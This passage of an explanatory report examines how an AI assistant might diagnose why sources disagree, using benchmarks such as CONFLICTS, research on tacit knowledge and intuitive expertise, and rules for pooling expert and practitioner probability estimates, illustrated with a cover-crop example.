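The assistant should correct plain errors, but those that come from real experience are hard to spot. *Satellite detection of cover crops and their effects on crop yield* found that Midwestern fields with cover crops tended to have low yields and poor soil, probably because farmers plant them where the land most needs help. After controlling for soil quality, the researchers found that cover crops were associated with an average maize yield gain of 0.65%. A farmer who compared covered fields with bare ones would see a real gap and could easily blame the cover crop. The 0.65% gain also conflicts with the 5.5% loss,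 although both figures come from satellite data. The study that found the loss covers only the 2019 and 2020 harvests and only long-term users of cover crops, which may or may not explain the difference.

Finally, people can agree on every fact and still give different advice because they hold different values. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) covers drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but make bleeding more likely. In the study, 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between treatments with different risks. The patients' choices gave a disabling stroke 16 times the weight of a less serious bleed, while the physicians' gave it 2.7 times.

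Suppose a drug prevents 10 disabling strokes per 1,000 people and causes 50 of the lesser bleeds. By the patients' weights, the benefit is 10 × 16 = 160 against a harm of 50, so the drug is worth taking. By the physicians' weights, the benefit is only 27, so it isn't. Some of the researchers worked for Janssen and Bayer, which sell an anticoagulant, and the result suits their employers. But *Patients' perspectives on taking warfarin* (Dantas, Thompson and colleagues, 2004) also cites earlier research in which patients accepted the risk of bleeding more readily than physicians did. An assistant can't correct either side here, but it can give the patient the numbers of strokes and bleeds and help her apply her own weights.

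One dispute can have several of these causes, as the one over ME/CFS did, so an assistant that stops at the first explanation may miss most of the disagreement.

### The CONFLICTS benchmark

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and Bar-Ilan University, is the most detailed attempt to make language models diagnose conflicts. It sorts disagreements among search results into types and gives each type an expected behaviour, the kind of reply a person would usually give. It also introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 search queries with their results.

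| Type | Queries | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Report the debate and summarise each view neutrally |
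| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the recent answer, and optionally mention the older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source |

The queries came from existing collections of changing, ambiguous or contested questions, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. Each query had about nine Google results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise read the relevant part of every result and labelled the query independently. They then discussed their differences, and a third annotator reviewed the label. To save reading time, the team showed the annotators a model's answer based on each result, which they could disregard. Annotators could choose "other" for a conflict that fitted none of the types, but they never did.

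The hardest distinction was between complementary information and conflicting opinions. The annotators had to ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. Someone can believe that buses are faster in one city and cars are faster in another, but not that fasting both helps and harms the same patient overall.

Even with the definitions and examples, five models picked the right type of conflict for only 53.1% to 65.3% of queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. A program that always guessed "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

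Cattan and colleagues then measured how much knowing the type of disagreement improved the models' replies. With ordinary instructions, 59% to 68% of replies followed the expected behaviour, as judged by a model that agreed with people on 89 of 100 test replies. Telling the models the correct type raised this share by 24 percentage points on average, and having them predict the type before answering raised it by 9 points. The replies contained the correct answer about equally often in all these conditions, so the improvement was in how they handled the disagreement.

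Performance improved most on queries involving conflicting opinions. With extra reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 36.2% of these queries as expected under ordinary instructions, 73.3% after predicting the type, and 87.9% when the researchers supplied the type. In the failures they examined, models gave a single view or leaned strongly towards one.

### Making the diagnosis cheaper

An assistant would have to run this diagnosis on every search, so cost and speed matter. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 decision models on the benchmark. A decision model reads the material and, instead of writing text, returns a probability for each option on a fixed list, in this case the five conflict types.

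The decision models chose the right type for 50.0% to 67.0% of the 406 queries set aside for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3%, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%. The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Khatri and colleagues also tried sending Gemini 3.8 Flash only the quarter of queries on which a decision model was least confident. For eight of the 11 decision models, this combination was not significantly less accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. An assistant can therefore afford to diagnose every conflict, but even the best system chose the wrong type for 30% of the test queries.

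In one failed experiment, the researchers split the diagnosis into simpler yes-or-no questions, including whether all the answers could be correct at the same time. One model answered yes to that question almost as often for contested topics as for complementary ones, and it labelled 89 of 102 contested queries as complementary. Splitting the diagnosis up lowered accuracy for all 11 models, and a revised version didn't beat the single direct question for any of them. A model that mistakes a contested topic for a complementary one will tell experts and practitioners who really disagree that they are both right.

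Knowing the type also helped less than it had in the original study. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the expected behaviour in 87.9% of replies without the type, 91.6% with a predicted type and 95.3% with the correct one. When a second model judged the same replies, the correct type still helped but the predicted type did not. *From Evidence to Judgment* trained models to diagnose the conflict before answering, and supplying the correct type raised their behaviour score by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement among its human reviewers on whether a reply suited its type was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement between the judge models and people was only 0.41. The 24-point gain therefore depends on which models answer and on who or what judges the replies.

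### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the five types records who is speaking. The conflict between the agronomists and the growers is complementary information if drainage explains it, and belongs under opinions or research outcomes if not. Either way, the label doesn't show that one estimate comes from trials and the other from memory, which the assistant needs to know when it weighs them.

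The benchmark also has too few false claims to test whether a model can recognise one. *From Evidence to Judgment* uses a larger set, with 37 cases of misinformation among 736 examples. Khatri and colleagues planted a wrong answer in one search result for each of 96 queries on which the sources had agreed. The decision models labelled between 7.3% and 66.7% of these as misinformation, and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1%. A wrong date in one source is a much simpler error than the facilitators' belief, which many sincere people shared.

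The rule requiring a neutral summary is a more serious problem. Cattan and colleagues put "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" in the same category, and expect a neutral account of the views on both. That suits the question about human nature, but a reader asking about paracetamol needs to know which answer the better studies support. Whenever most of the good evidence is on one side, the rule would produce false balance, and a model that rightly favoured that side would lose marks.

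An annotator could avoid this by labelling the weaker side misinformation, but would first have to decide who is right, which is easy to get wrong. The instructions for predicting the type give an example of misinformation in which one source names Tel Aviv as the capital of Israel and another "correctly states Jerusalem". Governments disagree about the status of Jerusalem, so a model trained on this example learns to treat a political dispute as a factual error.

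### The grower's field

Suppose that drainage really does explain the disagreement in the wet valley. A cover crop raises the next maize yield with probability 0.85 on drained land and 0.25 on undrained land. The figure for any group of farms then depends on how many of them have drained fields:

probability for the group = 0.85 × share drained + 0.25 × share undrained

Eleven of the 12 trial sites had drained land, but only one of the 12 local farms does:

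trials: 0.85 × 11/12 + 0.25 × 1/12 = 0.80

local farms: 0.85 × 1/12 + 0.25 × 11/12 = 0.30

Both groups are right about the land they know. The average of their estimates, 0.55, doesn't fit any farm, because every field in the example is either drained or undrained. Using the average could also harm a grower who buys seed whenever the chance is better than even. She would buy it at 0.55, but on 11 of the 12 local farms the crop would probably not raise the grower's yield.

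The assistant should ask the grower whether her field has drains. The answer is 0.85 if it does and 0.25 if it doesn't. If she doesn't know, the best estimate is the local figure of 0.30, because her field is in the valley and not on a trial site.

To find out whether drainage is the reason, the assistant would need descriptions of the trial sites and some knowledge of the valley's soils. It could also look at the exceptions. If the explanation is right, the one undrained trial site should have done badly, and the one grower with a drained field should have had good results. Two farms are weak evidence, but if that grower lost yield too, the assistant should start to doubt the explanation.

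General knowledge is a poor substitute for this check. In the Midwest study that NASA describes, cover crops reduced yields more on drier fields, perhaps because they compete with maize for water. An assistant that assumed wet ground was always the problem would give some Midwestern farmers the wrong advice.

Assistants also differ in how readily they ask. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models clinical cases with incomplete evidence and let them decide, ask for more information or defer. Given the same evidence, two models chose different actions in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases, depending on the pair. If farming questions are similar, whether the grower hears about drainage may depend on which assistant she uses.

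### Separating facts from values

The grower can judge from the drainage whether the cover crop will probably raise her yield, but not whether she should plant it. Cover crops also reduce erosion and fertiliser runoff. An agronomist who cares about these benefits may recommend one even where yields fall slightly, while a grower who rents her field by the year may care only about the next harvest. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary dispute.

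*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) shows how to divide such a question. For a nuclear power plant, how many cancers it will cause each year is a question of fact, while how many people should accept in exchange for the electricity is a question of values.

The harder task is to word the factual part so that evidence could prove it wrong. Mazur tried this as a referee in a dispute over high-voltage power lines. Marino and Becker, critics of the lines, first claimed that the fields around them can cause biological effects in people, that such effects are likely, and that nobody can show the fields to be harmless. Experts on the other side objected that most of this was untestable. No study can show that an effect is impossible, and "likely" sets no threshold.

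Marino and Becker then rewrote their list. They claimed that people exposed to the field of a specified line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, bodily functions and behaviour, and they named ways to measure each. One opposing expert still found this almost impossible to judge, but two found it specific enough to disagree with. The exchange also showed that Marino and Becker had misunderstood one opponent. They had thought he considered biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur he did not.

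This was a small trial, and two of its three reporters had taken a side in the dispute. The experts who defended the lines also refused to go on to a debate, partly because they feared it would lend their critics credibility. An assistant doesn't need their consent to compare their claims, but it can't ask a source to clarify a vague claim, so it has to reword the claim itself and say that it has done so.

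"Cover crops can hurt maize" has the same fault as the first list, because no harvest could disprove it. A testable version is "On undrained fields in this valley, maize usually yields less after a winter rye crop than after bare ground." The value question is how much maize the grower would give up to keep more of her soil.

If the assistant skips this step, its own priorities may decide the matter. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. They were forced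 to choose, so the test doesn't show whether they would otherwise have explained the disagreement. But patients who bring the same dilemma to one of these models and ask for a recommendation will usually get the same one, even when physicians are divided.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate facts from values cleanly. In *Fact and Value*, Dupré questions the view that science deals only in facts and that values come in when people apply the results. Heather Douglas notes wide agreement that values guide which projects scientists choose and limit the methods they may use. She and others argue that values also have a place in judging the evidence, because deciding that a claim has enough support risks a mistake that may hurt someone.

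Mazur and colleagues give the example of a radiation study that narrowly misses statistical significance. By convention, scientists call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A figure of 6% would miss that threshold but still suggest that radiation had caused cancers. Someone who worries most about missing a danger would act on the result, while someone who worries most about false alarms would wait, and measurement can't settle which of them is right.

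Mazur and colleagues reply that it is enough to remove the blatant value judgments. They see no need for a complete separation, since values that all sides share can stay in the factual statement without causing trouble. This works for the grower, because she and the agronomists mean the same thing by a tonne of maize. It works less well for ME/CFS, where the two sides disagreed about how well a patient must be to count as recovered. There the assistant should give both recovery rates, each with its definition of recovery, and let the patient decide which definition matches the recovery she hopes for.

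## How much weight practical experience deserves

Drainage would explain why the agronomists say 0.80 and the growers say 0.30, but the evidence for that explanation comes partly from the growers, who know which fields flood. The assistant has to decide separately how far to trust the growers on drainage and on the effect of a cover crop on maize, because thirty seasons on the same land can teach a person a great deal about how it drains but very little about what a cover crop does to maize.

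### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term "tacit knowledge", liked to use cycling as an example. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that a cyclist knows how to ride but can't say how she keeps her balance. She may even ride well with a completely wrong theory of how she does it. Yet in some sense she must know the separate movements, because she coordinates them every time she rides.

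In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi wrote out the rule that she follows. A rider who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve on the side towards which she is falling, and the radius of that curve depends on her speed and on how far she has tipped:

radius ∝ speed² ÷ angle of imbalance

A rider who doubles her speed at the same tilt needs a curve with four times the radius. This rule doesn't help a beginner, who would fall before she had worked it out. It can guide her riding only once she follows it without thinking.

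Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what a person attends to from what she relies on while attending to it. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on sensations in her hands and inner ear. If she attends to those sensations instead, her riding suffers, just as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may have to stop playing. Researchers can film a skill and identify some of its movements, but a learner who has practised each movement separately must still work out how to combine them.

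Teaching does not remove the difficulty. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, then learn at the bedside what those symptoms look like. A good teacher can point to examples, but each student has to work out for herself what they have in common, and afterwards she can't fully explain it either.

Polanyi also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked. So a person's judgment can be better than the reasons he gives for it. A grower may be right that the soil is too wet to sow but wrong about how he can tell. But being unable to explain a judgment is no evidence that it is correct, since the facilitators in facilitated communication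 couldn't explain their mistaken judgments either.

### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions impressed him. They wrote a paper together to find out where they disagreed, and ended up agreeing on most of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuitive judgment deserves trust when it meets two conditions:

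- The environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes.
- The person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Nobody knows which card will come next in poker, but a good player can use cues to improve her results over many hands. A practitioner's confidence is not a reason to trust an intuition, because people can feel just as sure of a worthless intuition as of a sound one.

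The conditions help explain why experience improves judgment in some jobs and not others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors among professionals who perform well, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning that someone can be skilled at some tasks in a job and unskilled at others, often without noticing the difference.

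Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback also has to be accurate. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which of his patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. In a milder case, a grower who expects a cover crop to fail may tend it less carefully, get a poor harvest and feel that he was right.

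For maize yields, the trouble is mostly the weather. Suppose that weather typically moves a field's yield up or down by 15% from one year to the next, and that a cover crop changes it by 5%, which is about the size of the effects in the satellite and field studies. A grower compares the average of several years with a cover crop with the average of the same number of years without one:

typical error = 15% × √(2 ÷ number of years of each kind)

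After three years with a cover crop and three without, the typical error is about 12%, more than twice the effect he is trying to detect. Reducing it to 2.5% would take 72 years of each.

A farmer could learn much faster whether cover crops raise yields by sowing one on half of the field every year, so that both halves get the same weather. If the halves still differ by about 6% in a typical year for other reasons, the error in his estimate after six years is 6% ÷ √6, or about 2.4%. Without a split field, even an observant farmer can hardly learn this from his own harvests.

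Each spring, a grower judges whether the ground will hold a tractor, drives onto it and finds out the same day whether he was right. Thirty springs of practice with such quick feedback give the assistant good reason to believe him when he says that a field stays wet until May.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

A large body of research compares experienced people with simple formulas, and the formulas usually do at least as well. The psychologist Paul Meehl began this research with a book in 1954. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the two methods clinical and mechanical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into an answer.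 Researchers apply both to the same cases, such as patients awaiting a diagnosis or prisoners seeking parole, and compare the predictions with what happened.

Of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted, 64 clearly favoured the mechanical method, 8 favoured the clinician, and 64 found them about equally accurate. They attributed those 8 to chance and to clinicians sometimes having information that the formula lacked. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which reported the full analysis, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap. A later analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also favoured statistical methods, by 13% in its most rigorous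 group of studies.

These results fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. Many of the studies concern how a person will behave months or years later, which is hard to predict, and a clinician may never learn the outcome. When the cues are weak, a formula has an advantage because it weights each cue the same way in every case, while a person's weights shift. Formulas can also do better when the cues are very strong, because people's attention lapses. But a formula needs records of past cases and their outcomes, and perhaps nobody has kept them for the valley.

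This research compares two ways of combining information. It doesn't show that experts predict better than practitioners, because experts often combine information informally too. If the agronomists read the trial reports, talked them over and settled on 0.80, their figure is a clinical prediction in Meehl's sense. It would be a mechanical one if they had put the valley's soil and rainfall into a model fitted to the trial results. The assistant should find out which they did before treating 0.80 as a measurement.

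According to the research, practitioners still have an important role because people are often good at gathering information, even when they combine it badly. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. The growers may know something comparable, such as that a collapsed culvert has left the lower fields under water since January. But Meehl and his colleagues also warned that clinicians think they have found such exceptions far too often, so the assistant should ask for a specific fact that it can check rather than accept a general claim that things are different here.

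### Expertise without certificates

Grain inspectors and soil judges show that people can become very skilled without a research degree. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to work out who should have a say in a technical decision if qualifications aren't the test. They describe two problems. The problem of legitimacy is that the public may reject decisions that certified experts make on their own. Sociologists had answered it by showing that useful knowledge exists outside the laboratory, which led to the problem of extension, or how far participation should extend to people without certificates.

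Collins and Evans would let anyone with relevant specialist experience, certified or not, contribute to the technical part of the decision. They call people like the Cumbrian farmers, whom this report counts as practitioners, "experience-based experts". They reject the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that the whole public has expertise that only small groups of specialists have.

Experience alone doesn't qualify someone to judge a technical question. Collins and Evans point out that a person can have vast experience of lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it, because anyone can do it straight away. Drawing up astrological charts does take skill, but that skill is irrelevant to a technical decision. Collins and Evans admit they have little to say about how to tell relevant fields from irrelevant ones, beyond noting that a sheep farmer's knowledge, unlike an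 astrologer's, is continuous with a radiation ecologist's.

They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field and add to it, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk usefully with the people who do that work. The farmers had contributory expertise about sheep on the fells, but they couldn't put it in the scientists' terms. The scientists could have solved this by learning enough about hill farming to understand what the farmers knew, since only one side needs to understand the other's language. In the United States, AIDS activists mastered the language of clinical trials themselves and then gained a say in how researchers ran them.

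This kind of expertise has a limited range. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no special authority outside their fields, so a physicist's view of cover crops counts for no more than any other citizen's. Local knowledge has limits too. People who live beside a proposed quarry know what it would do to their surroundings, but may know little about what the stone is worth to the rest of the county.

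People can also see an event for themselves and misunderstand it. In 1984, American officials deliberately crashed an airliner to test a fuel designed to reduce fires. Television viewers saw the aircraft burn and concluded that the fuel had failed. Specialists noted that the crash had been more severe than planned, that a steel pylon had pierced an engine, and that some passengers could have escaped. A grower who sees a poor stand of maize after rye may likewise be unable to tell what it means.

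Owning something doesn't make a person an expert on it. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would gain the right to decide about the sheep without gaining the farmers' knowledge of them.

### What the critics say

Collins and Evans used Brian Wynne's research on the farmers, but Wynne thinks they misread the dispute. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) says his main concern was never how much expertise the public has. People often disagree with scientists about what matters and which questions deserve an answer. An official who calls a new technology a "risk issue" has already decided that people are worried only about risk, when they may also be worried about depending on an institution they distrust. Wynne also doubts that anyone can separate the technical and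 political parts of a decision, because each shapes the other and institutions then present the result as pure science.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, makes a related objection in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argues that public participation adds missing knowledge and also lets people challenge how officials have framed the questions they give to experts. In *Technologies of Humility*, she urges governments to examine how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how society will learn from what happens.

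The fullest reply is in *Expertise revisited II* (2016), by Collins, Evans and Weinel. It separates political framing (choosing the questions and priorities) from technical formulation (deciding what kinds of knowledge a question requires). Framing belongs to the political process, which takes priority in a democracy. Policymakers may reject expert advice as long as they don't misrepresent how strongly the experts agree. On this account, the scientists in Cumbria made a technical mistake by treating the problem as one of isotopes, soil and vegetation, when it was about farming sheep on radioactive pasture. Describing it as a farming problem would have brought the farmers in.

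The reply gives framing a role, but somebody still has to decide which kinds of knowledge are relevant. Collins and colleagues would leave this to specialists in the field, with help from social scientists who understand expertise. They acknowledge that politicians, lay people and scientists have all judged this badly. Wynne's worry remains, because specialists may leave out whatever they don't recognise as relevant.

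An assistant avoids some of this difficulty because the grower has chosen the question herself, but her neighbours may have answered a different one. When asked whether a cover crop "works", they may be thinking of the extra labour in spring and the risk of sowing late as well as the yield. Their 0.30 would then be a poor estimate of the chance that it will raise the harvest, even if it is a reasonable estimate of whether it is worth the trouble.

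### Too little credit and too much

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they deserve. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, give the example of health services that discount women's reports of their symptoms and pain. They also cite research showing that social media platforms remove a disproportionate amount of transgender health information, partly because hostile users file false reports. An assistant that learns from what remains online may never encounter the information that was removed.

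Testimonial injustice by definition involves prejudice. An assistant that gives the growers' yield estimates little weight because weather hides the effect is judging the evidence. If it did so because the growers write in dialect or post on a forum, that would be testimonial injustice, even if the estimates turned out to be wrong. It would also be a practical mistake, because the assistant would be discarding information for a reason unrelated to its quality.

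Ajmani and colleagues argue that people should be able to state their own gender identity without anyone questioning it. That principle doesn't extend to every claim from experience. A patient is usually the best authority on whether she is in pain, but she may be wrong about what causes it. The assistant should accept her report of the pain and look for other evidence about the cause.

Researchers can undervalue testimony without meaning to. Sun (2026), in *Designing for Patient Voice in Interactive Health*, argues that health technology researchers usually count patients' experience as knowledge only after turning it into themes and design requirements. This can lose details such as the order of events or the patient's own doubts. But it also makes accounts easier to compare, and an assistant that reads several hundred of them has to do some of this conversion.

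An assistant can just as easily give practitioners too much credit. The people who speak up may not be typical. A grower whose maize failed has something to report, while one whose yield rose slightly may not have noticed. Dropout can also skew the reports. Patients who recover tend to leave an online support group, so those who stay can make a treatment look worse than it is. On farms, a new method can look better than it is because growers who lost money on it may have given up farming.

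The twelve growers may also be repeating one rumour, and social ties affect what people are willing to say. Wynne describes a Cumbrian farmer whose brother worked at the Sellafield nuclear plant. Blaming the plant for the contamination would have strained his family and local ties, while his farming contacts further away were convinced it was to blame. Such ties help explain why some farmers kept their suspicions private. An assistant that counted public statements would have misjudged both what these farmers believed and how independently they had come to believe it.

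### Five questions for any source

An assistant can turn all this into five questions. Suppose it finds the following details in the notes of the meeting where the twelve growers gave their estimate.

| Question | The twelve growers |
|---|---|
| What did they observe? | Seven had grown a cover crop. One of them weighed the maize from covered and bare halves of a field, and the other six judged by the whole harvest. |
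| How often? | The one with the split field did it for six years. Four others tried a cover crop once, all in the same wet spring. |
| With what feedback? | They learn within a day whether the soil will bear a tractor. They learn the yield months later, and for most of them the weather hides the cause. |
| How independently? | The five who had never grown a cover crop had heard about it from the four who had the bad spring. |
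| On which part of the question? | All twelve know when the valley's fields dry out. Only the one with the split field has good evidence about yield. |

On yield, the notes show that 0.30 rests mainly on one careful record, one bad spring and two growers with a few uncontrolled seasons, so it deserves less weight than a verdict from twelve farmers would. The assistant should give the split field the most weight. If the covered half yielded less in five of the six years, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad for the cover crop about 11% of the time. That is decent evidence about his field, and it bears on hers if the two fields drain alike. The assistant should take all twelve farmers seriously on when the ground dries, including the five who have never grown a cover crop.

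The assistant should question the agronomists just as closely. Their trials compared yields on neighbouring plots at 12 sites. Because the plots were side by side, weather had little effect on the comparison. That is much better evidence about yield than most growers have. But if 11 of the sites had drained land, the trials are weak evidence about a field that stays wet. Research staff may also have cleared the cover crop on the right day, which a farmer with one tractor may not manage in a wet April.

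The five questions don't cover honesty or motive. Collins and Evans suggest checks that don't require technical knowledge, such as whether a source contradicts itself, has made unreliable claims before or stands to gain from being believed. A seed merchant who recommends rye may be right, but the assistant should look for support from someone who doesn't sell it.

### What questions can recover

A language model can learn about practical work only from what people have written down, recorded or can tell it when asked. Photographs of a field help, but they don't show how much the soil gives underfoot, which an apprentice can feel by walking the field with the farmer.

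This limit may matter less than it seems. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to talk about their work as they did, without doing any of it himself. In one test, he and a physicist each answered questions about the field in writing, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, propose that, in principle, someone who has only talked with practitioners can match their fluency in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They expected it to fail when they tested blind people's command of sighted people's language, but it held up.

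In the 1990s, Collins argued that computers could not become intelligent because they could not be socialised. Current models discuss farming and medicine fluently, which is evidence against his view, at least for conversation. But Collins learned by talking to physicists every week, and he and Evans suspect that when someone loses touch with practitioners, their language will drift away from the practice. A model learns mainly from writing, and many farmers write down little of what they know. Some publications help fill this gap. Sun notes, for example, that *The BMJ* runs a series of short articles in which patients and carers tell doctors what they have learned.

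How much an assistant can recover by asking depends on why the knowledge is tacit. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't, because it is secret, because nobody asked, or because they assume that everyone knows it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
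- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community, like knowing how to ride that bicycle in a particular city's traffic.

Asking questions works best for drawing out relational knowledge. For example, a grower may never have mentioned that everyone in the valley sows the lower fields last, because everyone there already knows it.

Careful questions can also draw out some of the knowledge that people believe they can't explain. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a unit for premature babies who could often tell that an infant was developing an infection before the blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first say how they knew, but when researchers asked them to go through particular cases in detail, they identified a range of cues that other nurses could learn. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection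 in adults.

An assistant could ask the grower similar questions about her own field, and suggest some for her to put to her neighbours:

- "Think of the last spring when you decided to wait before sowing. What did you notice first?"
- "What would somebody new to the valley have missed?"
- "When did a field last surprise you?"
- "Did you see the maize fail yourself, or did someone tell you about it?"
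- "Have you ever had covered and bare ground side by side in the same year?"
- "What would have to be different about a field for you to try rye on it?"

The answers still need checking, because a person who has never thought about how she does something may invent an explanation when asked. The people in the shock experiment named the wrong syllables. So the assistant should treat a practitioner's reasons as ideas to test and, where it can, also ask for judgments. The grower could ask an experienced neighbour to walk six fields in March and say which will be fit to sow by the end of April. If he gets nearly all of them right for several years, she has good reason to trust him about her own field, even if he can only say that it feels wrong underfoot.

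## Combining the estimates into one

Suppose the assistant has checked for hidden differences, such as drainage, and found none that explain the gap. The agronomists and the growers are answering the same question about the same field, but the agronomists still say 0.80 and the growers 0.30. The assistant can now pool the two figures using one of several rules, which give different results because they rest on different assumptions about where the figures came from.

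### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

combined probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 0.55. If the assistant trusts the trials more and weights the agronomists at 0.7 and the growers at 0.3, the estimate is 0.65.

Logarithmic pooling uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not, so 0.80 is odds of 4 and 0.30 is odds of 3/7, or about 0.43. For a yes-or-no question, the rule raises each group's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

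combined odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂

Equal weights give combined odds of √(4 × 3/7), or about 1.31. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.57. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively, give a probability of 0.67.

Bayesian updating treats each figure as a summary of separate evidence. It starts from a prior, which is the probability that was reasonable before either group reported, and measures how far each group has moved from it:

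combined odds = prior odds × (odds₁ ÷ prior odds) × (odds₂ ÷ prior odds)

A prior of 0.50 has odds of 1, so the combined odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.71, and the probability is 0.63. A different prior can change this result a lot. If cover crops raised maize yields on only 30% of similar farms, the growers' 0.30 would equal the prior and add no information, so the combined probability would be the agronomists' 0.80.

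Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, match pooling rules to the information people have. Logarithmic pooling suits people who have seen the same information but interpret it differently. Bayesian updating, which they call multiplicative pooling, suits people who share some background knowledge but otherwise have separate information. They argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure that gives everyone a say, but not as a way of reflecting the evidence.

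Each rule has a useful property and lacks another:

| Rule | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The answer for an outcome depends only on the probabilities people gave that outcome | The same answer whether shared news arrives before or after pooling |
| Logarithmic | The same answer whether shared news arrives before or after pooling | An answer that stays the same when somebody divides the other outcomes more finely |
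| Bayesian | The same answer whether one source uses its private news before pooling or the group adds it afterwards | A guarantee that when everyone gives the same figure, the answer is that figure |

Suppose a new trial doubles everyone's odds. If both groups update first, they reach 0.89 and 0.46, which average to 0.68. If the assistant averages first, it gets 0.55, and updating raises that to 0.71. Dietrich and List warn that someone could exploit this difference by choosing when to release the news. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.72 in either order.

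Logarithmic pooling has trouble with more than two outcomes, because the probability it gives one outcome can depend on whether the others are grouped together. Suppose the agronomists give 0.80 to a gain in yield, 0.05 to no change and 0.15 to a loss, while the growers give 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Pooling only gain against no gain puts the probability of a gain at 0.57. Pooling all three outcomes raises it to 0.60, although neither group has changed its estimate of a gain. Linear pooling gives 0.55 either way.

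When both groups say 0.80, Bayesian updating from an even prior gives 0.94. That is reasonable if each group has its own evidence, because together they know more than either does alone. If they read the same trial report, 0.94 is too high.

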